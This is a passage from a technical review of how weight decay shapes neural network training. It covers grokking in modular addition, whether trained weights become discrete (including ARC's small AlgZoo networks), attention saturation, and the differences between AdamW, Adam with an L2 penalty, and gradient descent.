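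|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102 | 18% |
| Low | 1 | 73 | 35% |
| Medium | 12 | 40 | 53% |
| High (λ = 1) | 18 | 32 | 49% |

More decay gave tidier arrangements throughout, but the highest setting did not give the best accuracy.

Muşat argues that without decay, the later layers can draw very narrow boundaries around the current positions of the sums, and the gradient then barely moves the embeddings. Decay keeps the later weights small and the boundaries wide, so the gradient pulls sums with the same answer together from further away. It also keeps the biases small, so the points where the ReLU units switch on stay close to the centre of the plane. Sums with the same answer then tend to line up along rays from the centre, which favours circles.

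To test whether these forces were sufficient, Muşat simulated 17 particles that moved only according to formulas for clustering and alignment. The particles formed the same grids and circles. Raising the alignment force from 0.5 to 2 increased the number of circles from 0 to 56 in 100 simulations. The formulas are simplified descriptions of the gradients and were not derived from the network, so the simulation shows only that such forces could produce the patterns.

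### How much decay these networks need

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured the effect of decay strength (λ) in over a thousand runs. Most used a four-layer transformer trained with AdamW on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97. Networks rarely generalised with λ below about 0.016, but nearly all did with λ = 0.1 or more. They also generalised sooner as decay increased, after 1,090 passes through the data at λ = 0.1 and 83 at λ = 2. At λ = 10, however, all attention heads ended up with identical patterns and the network failed to learn the task.

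Increasing weight decay 20-fold made generalisation about 13 times faster. This is close to the inverse relationship between decay and time to generalise that the small-decay theorems predict, although they do not cover cross-entropy or AdamW.

The lower boundary may partly reflect how long the networks trained. In one set of runs of 10,000 passes through the data, the boundary for the smaller transformer was at λ = 0.0077. If decay follows the PyTorch form, a weight that received no gradient at that setting would have shrunk by roughly half by the end of the run. At λ = 0.003 it would have kept about three quarters of its original size, and only 7 of 40 networks generalised. At λ = 0.07 it would have kept less than 1%, and all 40 generalised. Networks just below the boundary might therefore have generalised with more time. Verma makes the related argument that the boundary depends on how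 far decay can shrink the weights within a fixed training time.

Training time cannot be the only factor, because the boundary was different for other types of network trained for just as long. It was 0.051 for a network without attention and 0.014 for Mamba, which processes its input step by step. Model size also mattered, since at λ = 1 a transformer with 0.8 million weights generalised reliably but one with 85 million collapsed.

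Generalisation was not always permanent either. When Verma continued training for 20,000 passes, 16 of 20 networks remained accurate, including all five trained with λ = 0.1.

Other experiments found similar limits. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained small ReLU networks on arithmetic modulo 97. The networks generalised with a weight decay of λ = 2 but not with λ = 10 or 50. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes 7,560 runs of ordinary gradient descent on addition modulo 23, with different learning rates and decay strengths. Depending on the combination of the two, networks failed to fit the data, memorised it, generalised, or fitted it and then forgot it.

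Verma also tried to separate the effect of the weight norm from that of the network's structure. In some runs, Verma reset two of the eight attention heads after the heads had begun to specialise. In others, Verma scaled the weights down once to a typical norm. At λ = 0.05, resetting the heads reduced how much the heads later differed, but scaling the weights had no significant effect. This suggests that specialisation depends on the pattern of the weights and not only on their size. The experiment leaves open whether limiting the norm could replace decay, because all the networks that completed training generalised in every group. It also leaves open whether specialised heads are easier to interpret, because Verma did not work out what the individual heads compute.

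### Does decay build the circuit or remove the rest?

Weight decay only pulls each weight towards zero, so the loss gradient has to create any wave pattern in a matrix. Once a network has memorised its examples, its training loss is close to zero and the gradient has little left to correct. But decay keeps weakening the memorised answers, so the gradient has to keep restoring them, and it can do so through a more efficient circuit.

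Some evidence suggests that the circuit needs weight decay to form. Nanda and colleagues saw no sign of the circuit without decay, and the weight norm was already falling while it developed. In Muşat's results, embeddings formed no circles without decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise concludes that decay acts as a threshold for the waves to appear in two-layer networks.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) presents evidence that ReLU networks contain most of the trigonometric algorithm before they generalise. Some networks were trained with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.4%, but the positions of their waves were still largely correct. An idealised network built from these positions reached 95.8% accuracy. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm instead of discovering one.

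Pearce and colleagues trained a small network without weight decay. It began to generalise but then switched to memorising, even though its embeddings were periodic. Someone who looked only at the embeddings could have wrongly concluded that the network was adding numbers on a circle.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) combines both accounts. It describes a network that first memorises with rough versions of the waves. Decay then removes the noise and refines the rest into a few clean frequencies. Measurements on other tasks suggest that the role of decay changes during training. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) examined the main direction in which the weights moved in networks that learned to match brackets or interpret simple commands. Before generalisation, the loss gradient accounted for 88–98% of the movement in this direction. At generalisation, decay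 accounted for at least 95%, and moving the weights further in this direction hardly changed the network's outputs.

The best evidence that weight decay makes the weights tidier, beyond helping the network generalise, comes from networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout instead. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Networks trained with half of their units switched off at each step learned to add correctly, and sums of cosines explained 86–89% of the variation in their logits. But their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (fully concentrated), they scored 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks trained with decay. Nanda and colleagues note that dropout itself encourages redundancy and that these networks may have needed longer training, so the comparison does not isolate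 the effect of decay. It does show that a network can add correctly in much the same way without embeddings that are easy to read.

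## Do trained weights collapse to discrete values?

Trained weights do sometimes cluster at a few values, but no experiment so far shows that weight decay causes this. In the clearest cases, the task or the activation function is a more likely cause. Researchers who need whole-number weights usually add something else to training that pushes weights toward whole numbers, or round the weights afterwards.

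### Four meanings of "discrete"

The word has several meanings in this literature, and a network can be discrete in one sense without the others:

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Every weight is either zero or clearly nonzero | (0, 0.37, 0, −1.92) |
| All nonzero weights have the same size | (0.45, −0.45, 0.45) |
| Weights are near whole numbers after a harmless rescaling | (0.5, −1, 0.5), which doubles to (1, −2, 1) |
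| Units or attention heads are fully on or fully off | A head that draws on a single position in the text |

Decay on products of weights can drive some weights to zero without making the rest equal. Minimising the L-infinity norm does tend to equalise weights, which is relevant to AdamW because theory links that optimiser to a limit on the largest weight. Saturation, the last meaning, describes the network's activity and does not restrict its weights.

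Some networks have discrete weights by design. In Mingard's logical formulas, for example, first-layer weights could only be −1, 0 or 1. The formulas show what such weights can express, but not whether ordinary training would produce them.

### Equal sizes in modular addition

The best-documented case of equal-size weights comes from modular addition. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* describes a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units trained on addition modulo 97. As the input number goes from 0 to 96, a unit's input weight jumps between a positive and a negative level of similar size, typically about 0.45, with intermediate values only where the sign changes. This square-wave pattern appeared with all 15 random seeds, and more than 230 of the 256 units were strongly periodic. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, by contrast, the embeddings followed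 smooth waves.

These networks used AdamW with λ = 1, but weight decay of this strength is not enough to produce equal sizes. With the same decay and other activation functions in place of ReLU, the units were still periodic but the square waves disappeared.

Hand-built networks suggest why ReLU matters. With 64 ReLU units, accuracy was 44% for square input waves and 37% for cosine waves. With 64 units that square their input, cosine waves did better, reaching 96% compared with 80% for square waves. Training may find the wave shape that works best with each activation function. The experiments varied the activation function, the number of units and the modulus, but not the strength of decay, so they don't show whether some decay is necessary.

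### Rescaling the AlgZoo networks

Whole-number weights appear in *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks published in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights, and the collection is meant as a test for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 3, 9, 5, the answer is the third position.

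These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a memory of what came before. The memory is a list **h** of unit activities, which starts at zero. For each new number x, the network updates it by

**h** ← ReLU(R**h** + **a**x)

where **a** holds the input weights and R the weights between units. After the last number, a matrix O turns **h** into a score for each position. Training minimised cross-entropy with, according to a footnote, "a small amount of weight decay".

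ARC then rescales each ReLU unit, which leaves the network's output unchanged. If a unit's input weight is 0.5, dividing all its incoming weights by 0.5 and multiplying all its outgoing weights by 0.5 turns the input weight into 1. A unit's connection to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it stays the same. Here is an invented example with two units:

| Weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
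| Input to unit 1, input to unit 2 | 0.5, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Unit 1 to itself, unit 2 to itself | −0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, −0.6 |
| Unit 2 to unit 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Unit 1 to unit 2 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Unit 1 to the two scores | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Unit 2 to the two scores | −1, 1 | −2, 2 |

Every nonzero input weight becomes ±1 whatever its original value, so these weights are not evidence that training favours whole numbers. Only the remaining weights can provide such evidence.

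### The network with ten weights

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two units and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000. After rescaling, its input weights are 1 and −1, and the weights between units have the form

R = [−p, q; r, −s]

with p and s between 0 and 1, and q and r at least 1. For the output weights, ARC's explanation needs only the signs. Unit 1 raises the score of the first position and lowers that of the second, and unit 2 does the opposite.

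Setting p, q, r and s to 1 and all output weights to 1 or −1 gives a whole-number network that ARC built by hand and that is always correct. After the network receives x, units 1 and 2 have activations ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). When y comes next, unit 1 receives −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + y, which equals y − x, and unit 2 receives x − y. Unit 1 is therefore active exactly when x is less than y.

But many other weights are just as accurate. Suppose that the output weights of the two units are equally strong. If x is positive and both units are active after the second step, their activities are y − px and rx − y. The difference is

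2y − (p + r)x

This has the right sign for every such pair if p + r = 2. For negative x, the same reasoning gives q + s = 2. A network with p = 0.6, r = 1.4, q = 1.3 and s = 0.7 therefore makes no errors. If the inputs are 10 and then 11, the activities are 5 and 3, so the network correctly picks the first position. The whole-number network is therefore one of a continuous range of perfect solutions.

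The trained network is very close to this range. In the regions where both units are active, the multipliers of x and y agree to about one part in 2,000. So training fixed a relationship between the weights precisely but left the individual weights free to take uneven values.

ARC's measure of explanations shows the same thing. It measures, in bits, how surprising the facts used in an explanation would be if they were coincidences. The explanation of this network totals about 40 bits, of which about 22 come from the multipliers being nearly equal and only 14 from the signs and rough sizes of the weights.

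Weight decay pulls the weights towards the whole-number solution here, but they do not reach it. For the symmetric solutions p = s = 1 − t and q = r = 1 + t, the sum of the squares in R is 4 + 4t², which is smallest at t = 0, where all four sizes are 1. But cross-entropy falls as the gap between the right and wrong scores grows, and a positive t widens that gap. For example, if x is positive and y is well above it, unit 1's activity rises from y − x to y − x + tx. Near t = 0, the reduction in cross-entropy is proportional to t and the increase in the penalty is proportional to t², so a small enough positive t always lowers the penalised loss. The exact whole-number network is therefore not a minimum at any strength of decay. The ranges ARC found fit this, since they allow self-connections weaker than 1 and cross-connections stronger than 1.

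Weight decay also pushes the weights toward a different scale. The squares of the whole-number network's ten weights add up to 10. Raising the input weights to ±1.19 and lowering the output weights to ±0.84 produces the same scores but reduces that sum to 9.66.

### Larger AlgZoo networks

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC explains it using approximate symmetries between its units and considers it more or less fully understood. The analysis again led to a better, hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy, so training had not found the tidiest solution.

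The third network has 16 units and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. After rescaling, some of its weights are close to −1, 0 and 1 and form a recognisable circuit. Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, they are approximately

unit 2 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

unit 4 ← ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

With exact weights, the numbers 2, 5, 3 and 7 would produce these activities:

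| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, unit 4 holds how much the new number exceeds it, and their sum is the current maximum. Units 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair. Unit 6, for example, compares the latest number with the maximum of all numbers except the one just before it. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network that computes this kind of "leave-one-out" maximum for all ten positions and reaches 99% accuracy.

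These five units have 85 incoming weights, about a fifth of the network's weights. ARC approximates 70 of them as 0 and the other 15 as 1 or −1. Choosing a scale for each unit accounts for five of those 15, so the other ten need an explanation.

The data can account for the round values here, as in the 1 + 1 = 2 example. A network that compares the first number with the tenth has to carry the first number through nine more steps without distortion. If the weights that carry it were 0.9 instead of 1, only 39% of the number would remain at the end.

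The other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC has not explained them, so near-whole numbers in part of the network have not made the whole network understandable. ARC's standard for an explanation is that someone can use it to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, at least as efficiently as by testing the network on random examples. ARC writes that meeting this standard for the 432-weight network would be a major breakthrough.

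ARC does not report a network trained without decay, and no follow-up appears to have varied the decay or the optimiser. AlgZoo therefore cannot show whether decay brought the weights closer to whole numbers, removed the connections around the circuit, or made little difference.

### Growing weights and saturated attention

Large weights can make a network's activity discrete, and decay should work against this. Attention converts scores into shares using the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Doubling both the query and the key weights multiplies every score by four:

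| Query and key weights | Scores | Shares of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 2, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| Doubled | 8, 4, 4 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Quadrupled | 32, 16, 16 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

When its weights are large enough, an attention head uses only the position with the highest score, or averages the top positions if they tie. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) call a network saturated when scaling up its weights has brought it to this limit. They prove that a network approaches saturation if all its weights grow without bound at the same rate. Saturation makes the network's activity discrete but not its weights, because the ratios between the weights can still be any numbers.

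Merrill and colleagues examined 104 stages in the training of T5, a 220-million-weight language model. The norm of the weights grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while the direction of the weight vector gradually settled. They also multiplied all the weights of several published models by 1,000 and compared the outputs before and after. The cosine similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, 0.65 for RoBERTa, and close to zero for untrained models other than T5.

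Smaller language models trained for the study reached a similarity of 1.00. Most attention heads in these models either attended to about one position or spread their attention over about 41, the average number available to them. In this case, growing weights made part of the network easier to describe, since the first kind of head can be summarized as "find the best match" and the second as "take the average".

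When Merrill and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW for one pass through a small dataset, strong decay prevented the norm from growing. They place the threshold for this effect between λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, which is inconsistent with their conclusion that growth is likely at 0.01. Their fully saturated models used PyTorch's default settings, which include λ = 0.01, so decay of that strength does not prevent saturation.

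This is unsurprising, because at a learning rate of 0.001 such decay would take about 69,000 steps to halve a weight that received no gradient, a hundred times as many as the decay in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment would take. The experiment with different decay strengths measured only the norm, so it does not show how much strong decay softens attention.

### Exact behaviour without discrete weights

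A network can also follow an exact rule with uneven weights and units that are not fully on or off. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained recurrent networks with two tanh units to add binary numbers. Each network reads one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and has to store whether to carry a 1.

The training loss was zero when the network gave the right digit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98, and it penalised probabilities outside that range. According to Anselmi, ordinary cross-entropy would keep enlarging the weights and make the network's memory fragile. Training of the 1986 family-tree network limited weight growth in a similar way.

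After small adjustments by hand, one network had input weights of 0.25 and −2.25 and recurrent weights of −0.4, −0.25, 3.5 and 2.1875. Anselmi proves that this network adds numbers of any length without error, and that slightly different weights would also work.

The network stores the carry in a combination of its two activities, −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂. In a hand calculation, this number stays within about 0.05 of zero when there is nothing to carry and between about 0.22 and 0.27 when there is. The gap between these ranges absorbs small errors. A person who looked only for whole-number weights or saturated units would miss this rule.

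### Adding a pull towards chosen values

Researchers who want weights that take only a few values have been adding other terms to the loss since the early 1990s, which suggests that weight decay alone does not reliably produce such weights.

In *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing* (1992), Nowlan and Hinton replaced the single Gaussian that corresponds to weight decay with a mixture of several Gaussians, each with its own centre, width and share of the weights. Training adjusts these along with the weights, so the centres do not have to be known in advance. The mixture pulls each weight towards every centre, but mostly towards the centre of the Gaussian most likely to have produced it.

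Suppose a mixture has two equally common Gaussians of the same width, centred on 0 and 1. If they are narrow, a weight of 0.8 moves towards 1 and a weight of 0.4 towards 0. Ordinary decay would move both towards 0. The learned centres can be any numbers, so this method produces groups of similar weights, which are not necessarily whole numbers.

In 1993, Craven and Shavlik used soft weight-sharing to help extract rules of the form "at least N of these M conditions hold". Such a rule describes a unit naturally when the weights for the M conditions are nearly equal, because then only the number of conditions that hold matters.

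Whole numbers matter more in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026). Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 and 1, and the units in these networks limit their output to the same range. A unit with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is the logic's version of AND. With a bias of 0, the unit computes min(1, x + y), the logic's version of OR. If all weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the biases have suitable values, a person can read the whole network as a formula.

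Leandro calls the process of driving weights to whole numbers crystallisation, and tests three ways of achieving it. One of them adds an L1 penalty and the following term for every weight:

w²(1 − w²) = w² − w⁴

The w² part is an ordinary L2 penalty. The −w⁴ part adds an outward push, which weight decay lacks, and this push is stronger than the L2 pull once the weight's magnitude exceeds about 0.71. The formula is flawed because it is zero at 1 but still falling, so the push continues beyond 1 and Leandro's procedure has to clip the weights back at the end. Using w²(1 − w²)² would give true minima at −1, 0 and 1.

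This method produced whole-number weights in all ten runs on each of six datasets, but only because its last step rounds them. On five of the datasets, all ten runs had identical accuracy, which Leandro interprets as a sign that the networks gave the same answer for every input. The L1 penalty probably removed useful weights before the other term could stabilise them. Leandro also presents a readable formula from a run on the heart disease data with 85% accuracy, which is inconsistent with the table's figure of 60% for all ten runs on that dataset.

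A second method used an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss, and nudged the weights towards whole numbers only late in training. The weights settled on whole numbers in all ten runs on MONK-3, a small benchmark with a known logical rule, but in none on a breast cancer dataset. Although the best-known MONK-3 run produced a short formula with 97% accuracy, the average was 71%, so whole-number weights can encode a rule that is easy to read but wrong.

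Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, make the weights discrete only after training. Each unit represents AND or OR, and its weights range from −1 to 1. A weight's size shows how strongly a condition belongs to the rule, and a negative weight stands for the condition's opposite. They train with Adam and an L1 penalty, which favours zeros, but still need a separate step to make the rules readable. In their example, a unit has the weights 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". Changing these to 1, −1 and 0 gives the rule "a ball that is not green".

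One of the procedures they found most reliable goes through the weights one by one, starting with the largest in the last layer. It sets each weight to either zero or ±1, whichever gives the lower loss. It then briefly retrains the parameters that are allowed to stay continuous and deletes weights that do not help. On tic-tac-toe boards, the resulting network recovered the exact rules for a win.

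Nowlan and Hinton found that soft weight-sharing generalised better than earlier penalties, including the sum of squared weights, but their comparison did not measure discreteness. Neither Leandro nor Perreault and colleagues test their networks with L2 decay alone, so their results do not prove that decay fails to produce discrete weights. But the need for an extra term or a rounding step is consistent with the formula for decay, which does not favour weights of 1 or −1.

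### A fair test of discreteness

Training the same network at several decay strengths, including zero, with many random seeds for each, could settle how much decay contributes. All the networks would need to reach similar accuracy, because otherwise a difference in the weights might only reflect that some had learned the task and others had not.

For ReLU networks, the next step is to scale every unit by the same rule and exclude the weights that this rule sets to 1 or −1. Researchers could then measure the distance from each remaining weight to the nearest allowed value. Leandro's measure is the sum of the squared distances, but it can be misleading under weight decay. For Perreault and colleagues' weights of 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15, the sum is 0.185. Dividing all three weights by ten lowers it to 0.011, only because the smaller weights are closer to zero. Researchers therefore need to count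 weights near zero separately and compare the distances of the others with those of similarly sized weights drawn from a smooth distribution.

The last measurement is accuracy on new data after rounding the weights. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the weights were already close to whole numbers. In the ten-weight network with equally strong output weights, the solution p = 0.6 and r = 1.4 rounds to 1 and 1, while p = 0.3 and r = 1.7 rounds to 0 and 2. Both rounded pairs still add up to 2, so the network remains perfectly accurate even though its weights were far from whole numbers. Similarly, in modular addition, accuracy stayed at 99.9% when the trained weights were replaced with ideal square waves at the input and cosines at the output, but also when they were replaced with cosines throughout. Accuracy therefore didn't show whether the input weights were closer to square waves or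 cosines.

A useful control changes the weights by the same amounts in random directions. If rounding does much less damage than these random changes, the rounded values are probably close to what the network computes. Rounding should use the nearest value, because choosing each value by its effect on the loss, as Perreault and colleagues do for a different purpose, amounts to further training. If decay makes weights discrete, then as λ rises from zero, the distances between the weights and their rounded values should shrink, both for weights that stay large and for those that vanish, and rounding should reduce accuracy less.

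## Does the account hold for Adam and AdamW?

The account holds only in part for Adam and AdamW. AdamW still shrinks weights that the loss does not maintain, but it does not generally lead training to the solution with the smallest L2 norm. In the simplest examples, it makes weights equal in size. Adam with an L2 penalty can settle at the same points as gradient descent with decay, but it shrinks individual weights at very uneven rates on the way. The difference matters because Nanda and colleagues, Verma and many others trained their networks with AdamW, while most of the theorems about small norms assume gradient descent.

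### Why the penalty and the decay differ

With an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient, λw, by √v̂, the recent size of that weight's gradients. As long as the penalty makes up only a small part of the gradient, it shrinks the weight by about ηλw/√v̂ per step. AdamW always takes off ηλw. Suppose that two weights both equal 1, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.001:

| Typical size of the weight's gradient | Shrinkage per step, Adam with an L2 penalty | Shrinkage per step, AdamW |
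|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The penalty shrinks the second weight a hundred times as fast as the first, although both are the same size. Weights with large gradients therefore shrink least.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) pointed out this problem in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, when common software libraries offered only the penalty and often called it weight decay. They proved that no L2 penalty reproduces the effect of decay if an optimiser scales the steps of different weights differently. In their image classification experiments, AdamW reduced the test error by 15% relative to Adam with the penalty. The best value of λ also depended less on the learning rate, which made both easier to tune.

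The contrast is greatest for a weight that has no effect on the loss. Its gradient comes only from the penalty, and Adam rescales this to a step of nearly η, however small λ is. With η = 0.001, the penalty shrinks such a weight from 1 to below 0.1 in under 2,000 steps, while AdamW with λ = 0.1 needs about 23,000. If the weight's gradient is noisy, though, the noise enlarges √v̂ and slows the penalty down.

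Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, traced the practical problem to Adam's running averages, in which the penalty can outweigh the loss gradient. They tested a version of Adam that still rescales the penalty but keeps separate running averages for the penalty and the loss gradient. On Atari games and German-to-English translation, this version performed about as well as decoupled decay, so the rescaling itself was not the main problem.

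Their scores for the game Qbert show how large the effect can be. With λ = 0.001, the average score was 356 with the ordinary penalty, 11,430 with decoupled decay and 11,369 with separate averages. The ordinary penalty scored 11,134 with λ = 0.000001. Bjorck and colleagues found no overall advantage of decoupled decay over a well-tuned penalty, and suggest that it became popular because it is easier to tune. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, likewise found that Adam's test error rose sharply once the penalty strength exceeded 0.05, whereas AdamW tolerated λ = 0.5.

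### Five ways to learn 1 + 2 = 3

The problem with the single example x = (1, 2) and target y = 3 shows how these differences affect the final weights. The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 3)², and training starts at (−1, 1), where the model outputs 1. With small decay, small steps and a negligible ε, the five methods end at these points:

| Method | Final weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent without decay | (−0.6, 1.8) |
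| Gradient descent with decay | near (0.6, 1.2) |
| Plain Adam | (−1/3, 5/3) |
| Adam with an L2 penalty, if it converges | near (0.6, 1.2) |
| AdamW | near (1, 1) |

The second input is twice the first, so the loss gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. Gradient descent moves w₂ twice as far, adding 0.4 to w₁ and 0.8 to w₂. With weight decay, gradient descent continues along the zero-loss line to the point with the smallest L2 norm.

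The gradient for w₂ is twice as large as the gradient for w₁, but so is its √v̂, so Adam moves both weights by equal steps. Each rises by 2/3, and the gap of 2 between them remains. If both weights had started at zero, Adam would have reached (1, 1) without weight decay. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) mentions an earlier proof that adaptive methods can reach solutions with equal-size weights in linear regression under certain conditions.

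Adam with an L2 penalty can come to rest only where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Rescaling a gradient does not change where it is zero, so the resting point is the same as for gradient descent.

AdamW also gives both weights equal steps from the loss, and these steps cannot change the gap between the weights. Decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, so it multiplies the gap by the same factor. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the gap halves about every 693 steps. Once the model fits its example, the weights slide along the zero-loss line as follows:

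| Gap, w₂ − w₁ | Weights | L2 norm | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−0.33, 1.67) | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| 1 | (0.33, 1.33) | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | (0.60, 1.20) | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | (0.87, 1.07) | 1.37 | 1.07 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The weights pass through the solution with the smallest L2 norm. After that, AdamW raises the L2 norm, even though its decay step shrinks both weights by the same percentage each time. The largest weight falls throughout, so in this example AdamW finds the solution with the smallest L-infinity norm.

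For any single example with nonzero inputs, the same reasoning gives weights of equal absolute value, though not necessarily whole numbers.

### Why more data and noise change the result

Loshchilov and Hutter proved a result that helps to explain where AdamW ends up. Suppose that Adam divided the gradient of each weight by a fixed number s. Decoupled decay would then have the same effect as adding this penalty to the loss before the division:

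(λ/2) Σ s w²

A weight with larger gradients has a larger s, so AdamW penalises it more heavily than an ordinary L2 penalty would. In the example, s is twice as large for w₂ as for w₁. On the zero-loss line, w₁² + 2w₂² is smallest at (1, 1), where it equals 3, compared with 3.24 at (0.6, 1.2). In real training, the divisors change at every step, so the formula is only a guide.

The ratio between the two gradients is constant when there is only one training example. With several, each weight's gradient is a sum over examples, whose contributions change as the model fits some before others. The ratio then varies during training, so Adam's steps are no longer equal and decay no longer simply closes the gap.

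Training on random samples of the data also adds noise to the gradients, and this noise enters √v̂. If both gradients in the example have strong noise of the same size, both weights have nearly the same divisor, so the steps are proportional to the gradients again and AdamW ends near (0.6, 1.2) instead of (1, 1). But if the noise comes from random errors in the target, the second gradient has twice as much noise as the first, and the weights still tend to (1, 1).

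Even ε can affect where the weights settle. If the learning rate falls so far that the gradients become much smaller than ε, the divisors for both weights are practically equal to ε, and the only resting point is close to (0.6, 1.2).

### What keeps a weight large under AdamW

Under gradient descent, a larger weight needs a larger loss gradient to balance the pull of decay. Under AdamW, that pull has to balance Adam's rescaled step. If √v̂ is roughly constant, this happens on average when

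λ|w| = |average gradient| / typical size of the gradient

The typical size is the root of the average squared gradient. The right side measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction. It is 1 for a gradient that never changes and close to 0 for one that mostly fluctuates. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 1 requires an average gradient that is 10% of the typical size. Multiplying the loss by 100 doesn't change this, because it multiplies both the average gradient and the typical size by 100.

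This undermines the interpretation of weight sizes that Rumelhart and colleagues proposed in 1986. In a network trained with AdamW, a weight may grow large despite having only a small effect on the loss, if its gradient is consistent. For example, on the one-weight loss (h/2)(w − 2)², gradient descent with λ = 0.1 left a weight with h = 0.01 at only 0.18, but AdamW without noise takes the weight to 2 for any positive h, as long as its gradients stay well above ε.

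Gradient noise partly restores the behaviour seen under gradient descent. If the gradient has random fluctuations of size σ that are much larger than its average, the balance point is approximately 2h/(h + λσ), which is the gradient descent formula with λσ in place of λ. Weights that matter little to the loss then stay small, but how much each weight shrinks depends on how noisy its gradient is.

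### A limit on the largest weight

The average gradient cannot exceed the typical size, so the balance equation implies that no weight settles above 1/λ in absolute value. Xie and Li prove a precise version of this for training on the full dataset at every step. If AdamW converges, it reaches a KKT point of the loss within this limit. At such a point, each weight either has a loss gradient of zero or sits at the limit, where moving it further out would lower the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl, a KKT point has the lowest loss possible within the limit.

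The proof starts from a simpler method, sign descent, which moves every weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss. With decay, its update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η sign(g)

This is a weighted average of the old weight and −sign(g)/λ, which is either 1/λ or −1/λ. Each step therefore moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards a corner of the box in which all weights lie between −1/λ and 1/λ. Weights that start inside the box never leave it. Xie and Li note that this is the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard technique for minimising a function within limits.

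AdamW is a smoothed version of sign descent, but a single Adam step can be larger than η. Xie and Li show that the average step still stays within the bound when β₁ ≤ β₂, and they give a counterexample for β₁ > β₂. The theorem also requires a smooth loss and learning rates that never increase and have an infinite sum.

To test the limit, Xie and Li trained a two-layer transformer on a small text dataset with λ = 1 and λ = 2. Under AdamW, the largest weight eventually stayed within the respective limits of 1 and 0.5 for three choices of β₁ and β₂. But with the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, some weights exceeded the limit because ηλ was larger than 1 − β₂. Under Adam, the largest weight kept growing. Using half the dataset per step gave similar results to using all of it, but Xie and Li expect weights are unlikely to reach the limit when the gradients are very noisy.

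At λ = 0.1, the usual setting for language models, the limit allows weights of up to 10. Few weights would grow that large anyway, so the theorem gives little information about which solution AdamW chooses. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.1, it permits (−1/3, 5/3), (0.6, 1.2) and (1, 1), because all three have zero loss and lie well inside the box. The preference for (1, 1) comes from the calculation of the gap, not from the theorem.

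With strong decay, the limit could make weights discrete without making them small. If the loss kept pushing many weights outwards, they would all stop at 1/λ or −1/λ, the largest magnitude allowed. But this cannot explain the square waves in the modular addition networks, whose weights clustered around 0.45 although the limit was 1.

Convergence is also a condition that AdamW can fail to meet. *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (2026) studies an idealised AdamW with infinitely small steps and constant decay. It gives conditions under which the weights settle at a point, and an example in which they stay bounded but never settle. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) constructs a sequence of linear losses for which AdamW, restricted to the interval from −4 to −2, settles at the wrong end. The loss changes from step to step, so this does not contradict Xie and Li's result.

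### Lion and Muon

Lion also uses decoupled decay, but it moves each weight according to the sign of a running average of its gradients. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion reaches a KKT point of the same box problem, with no weight above 1/λ. In the two-weight example, Lion also takes equal steps and tends to (1, 1).

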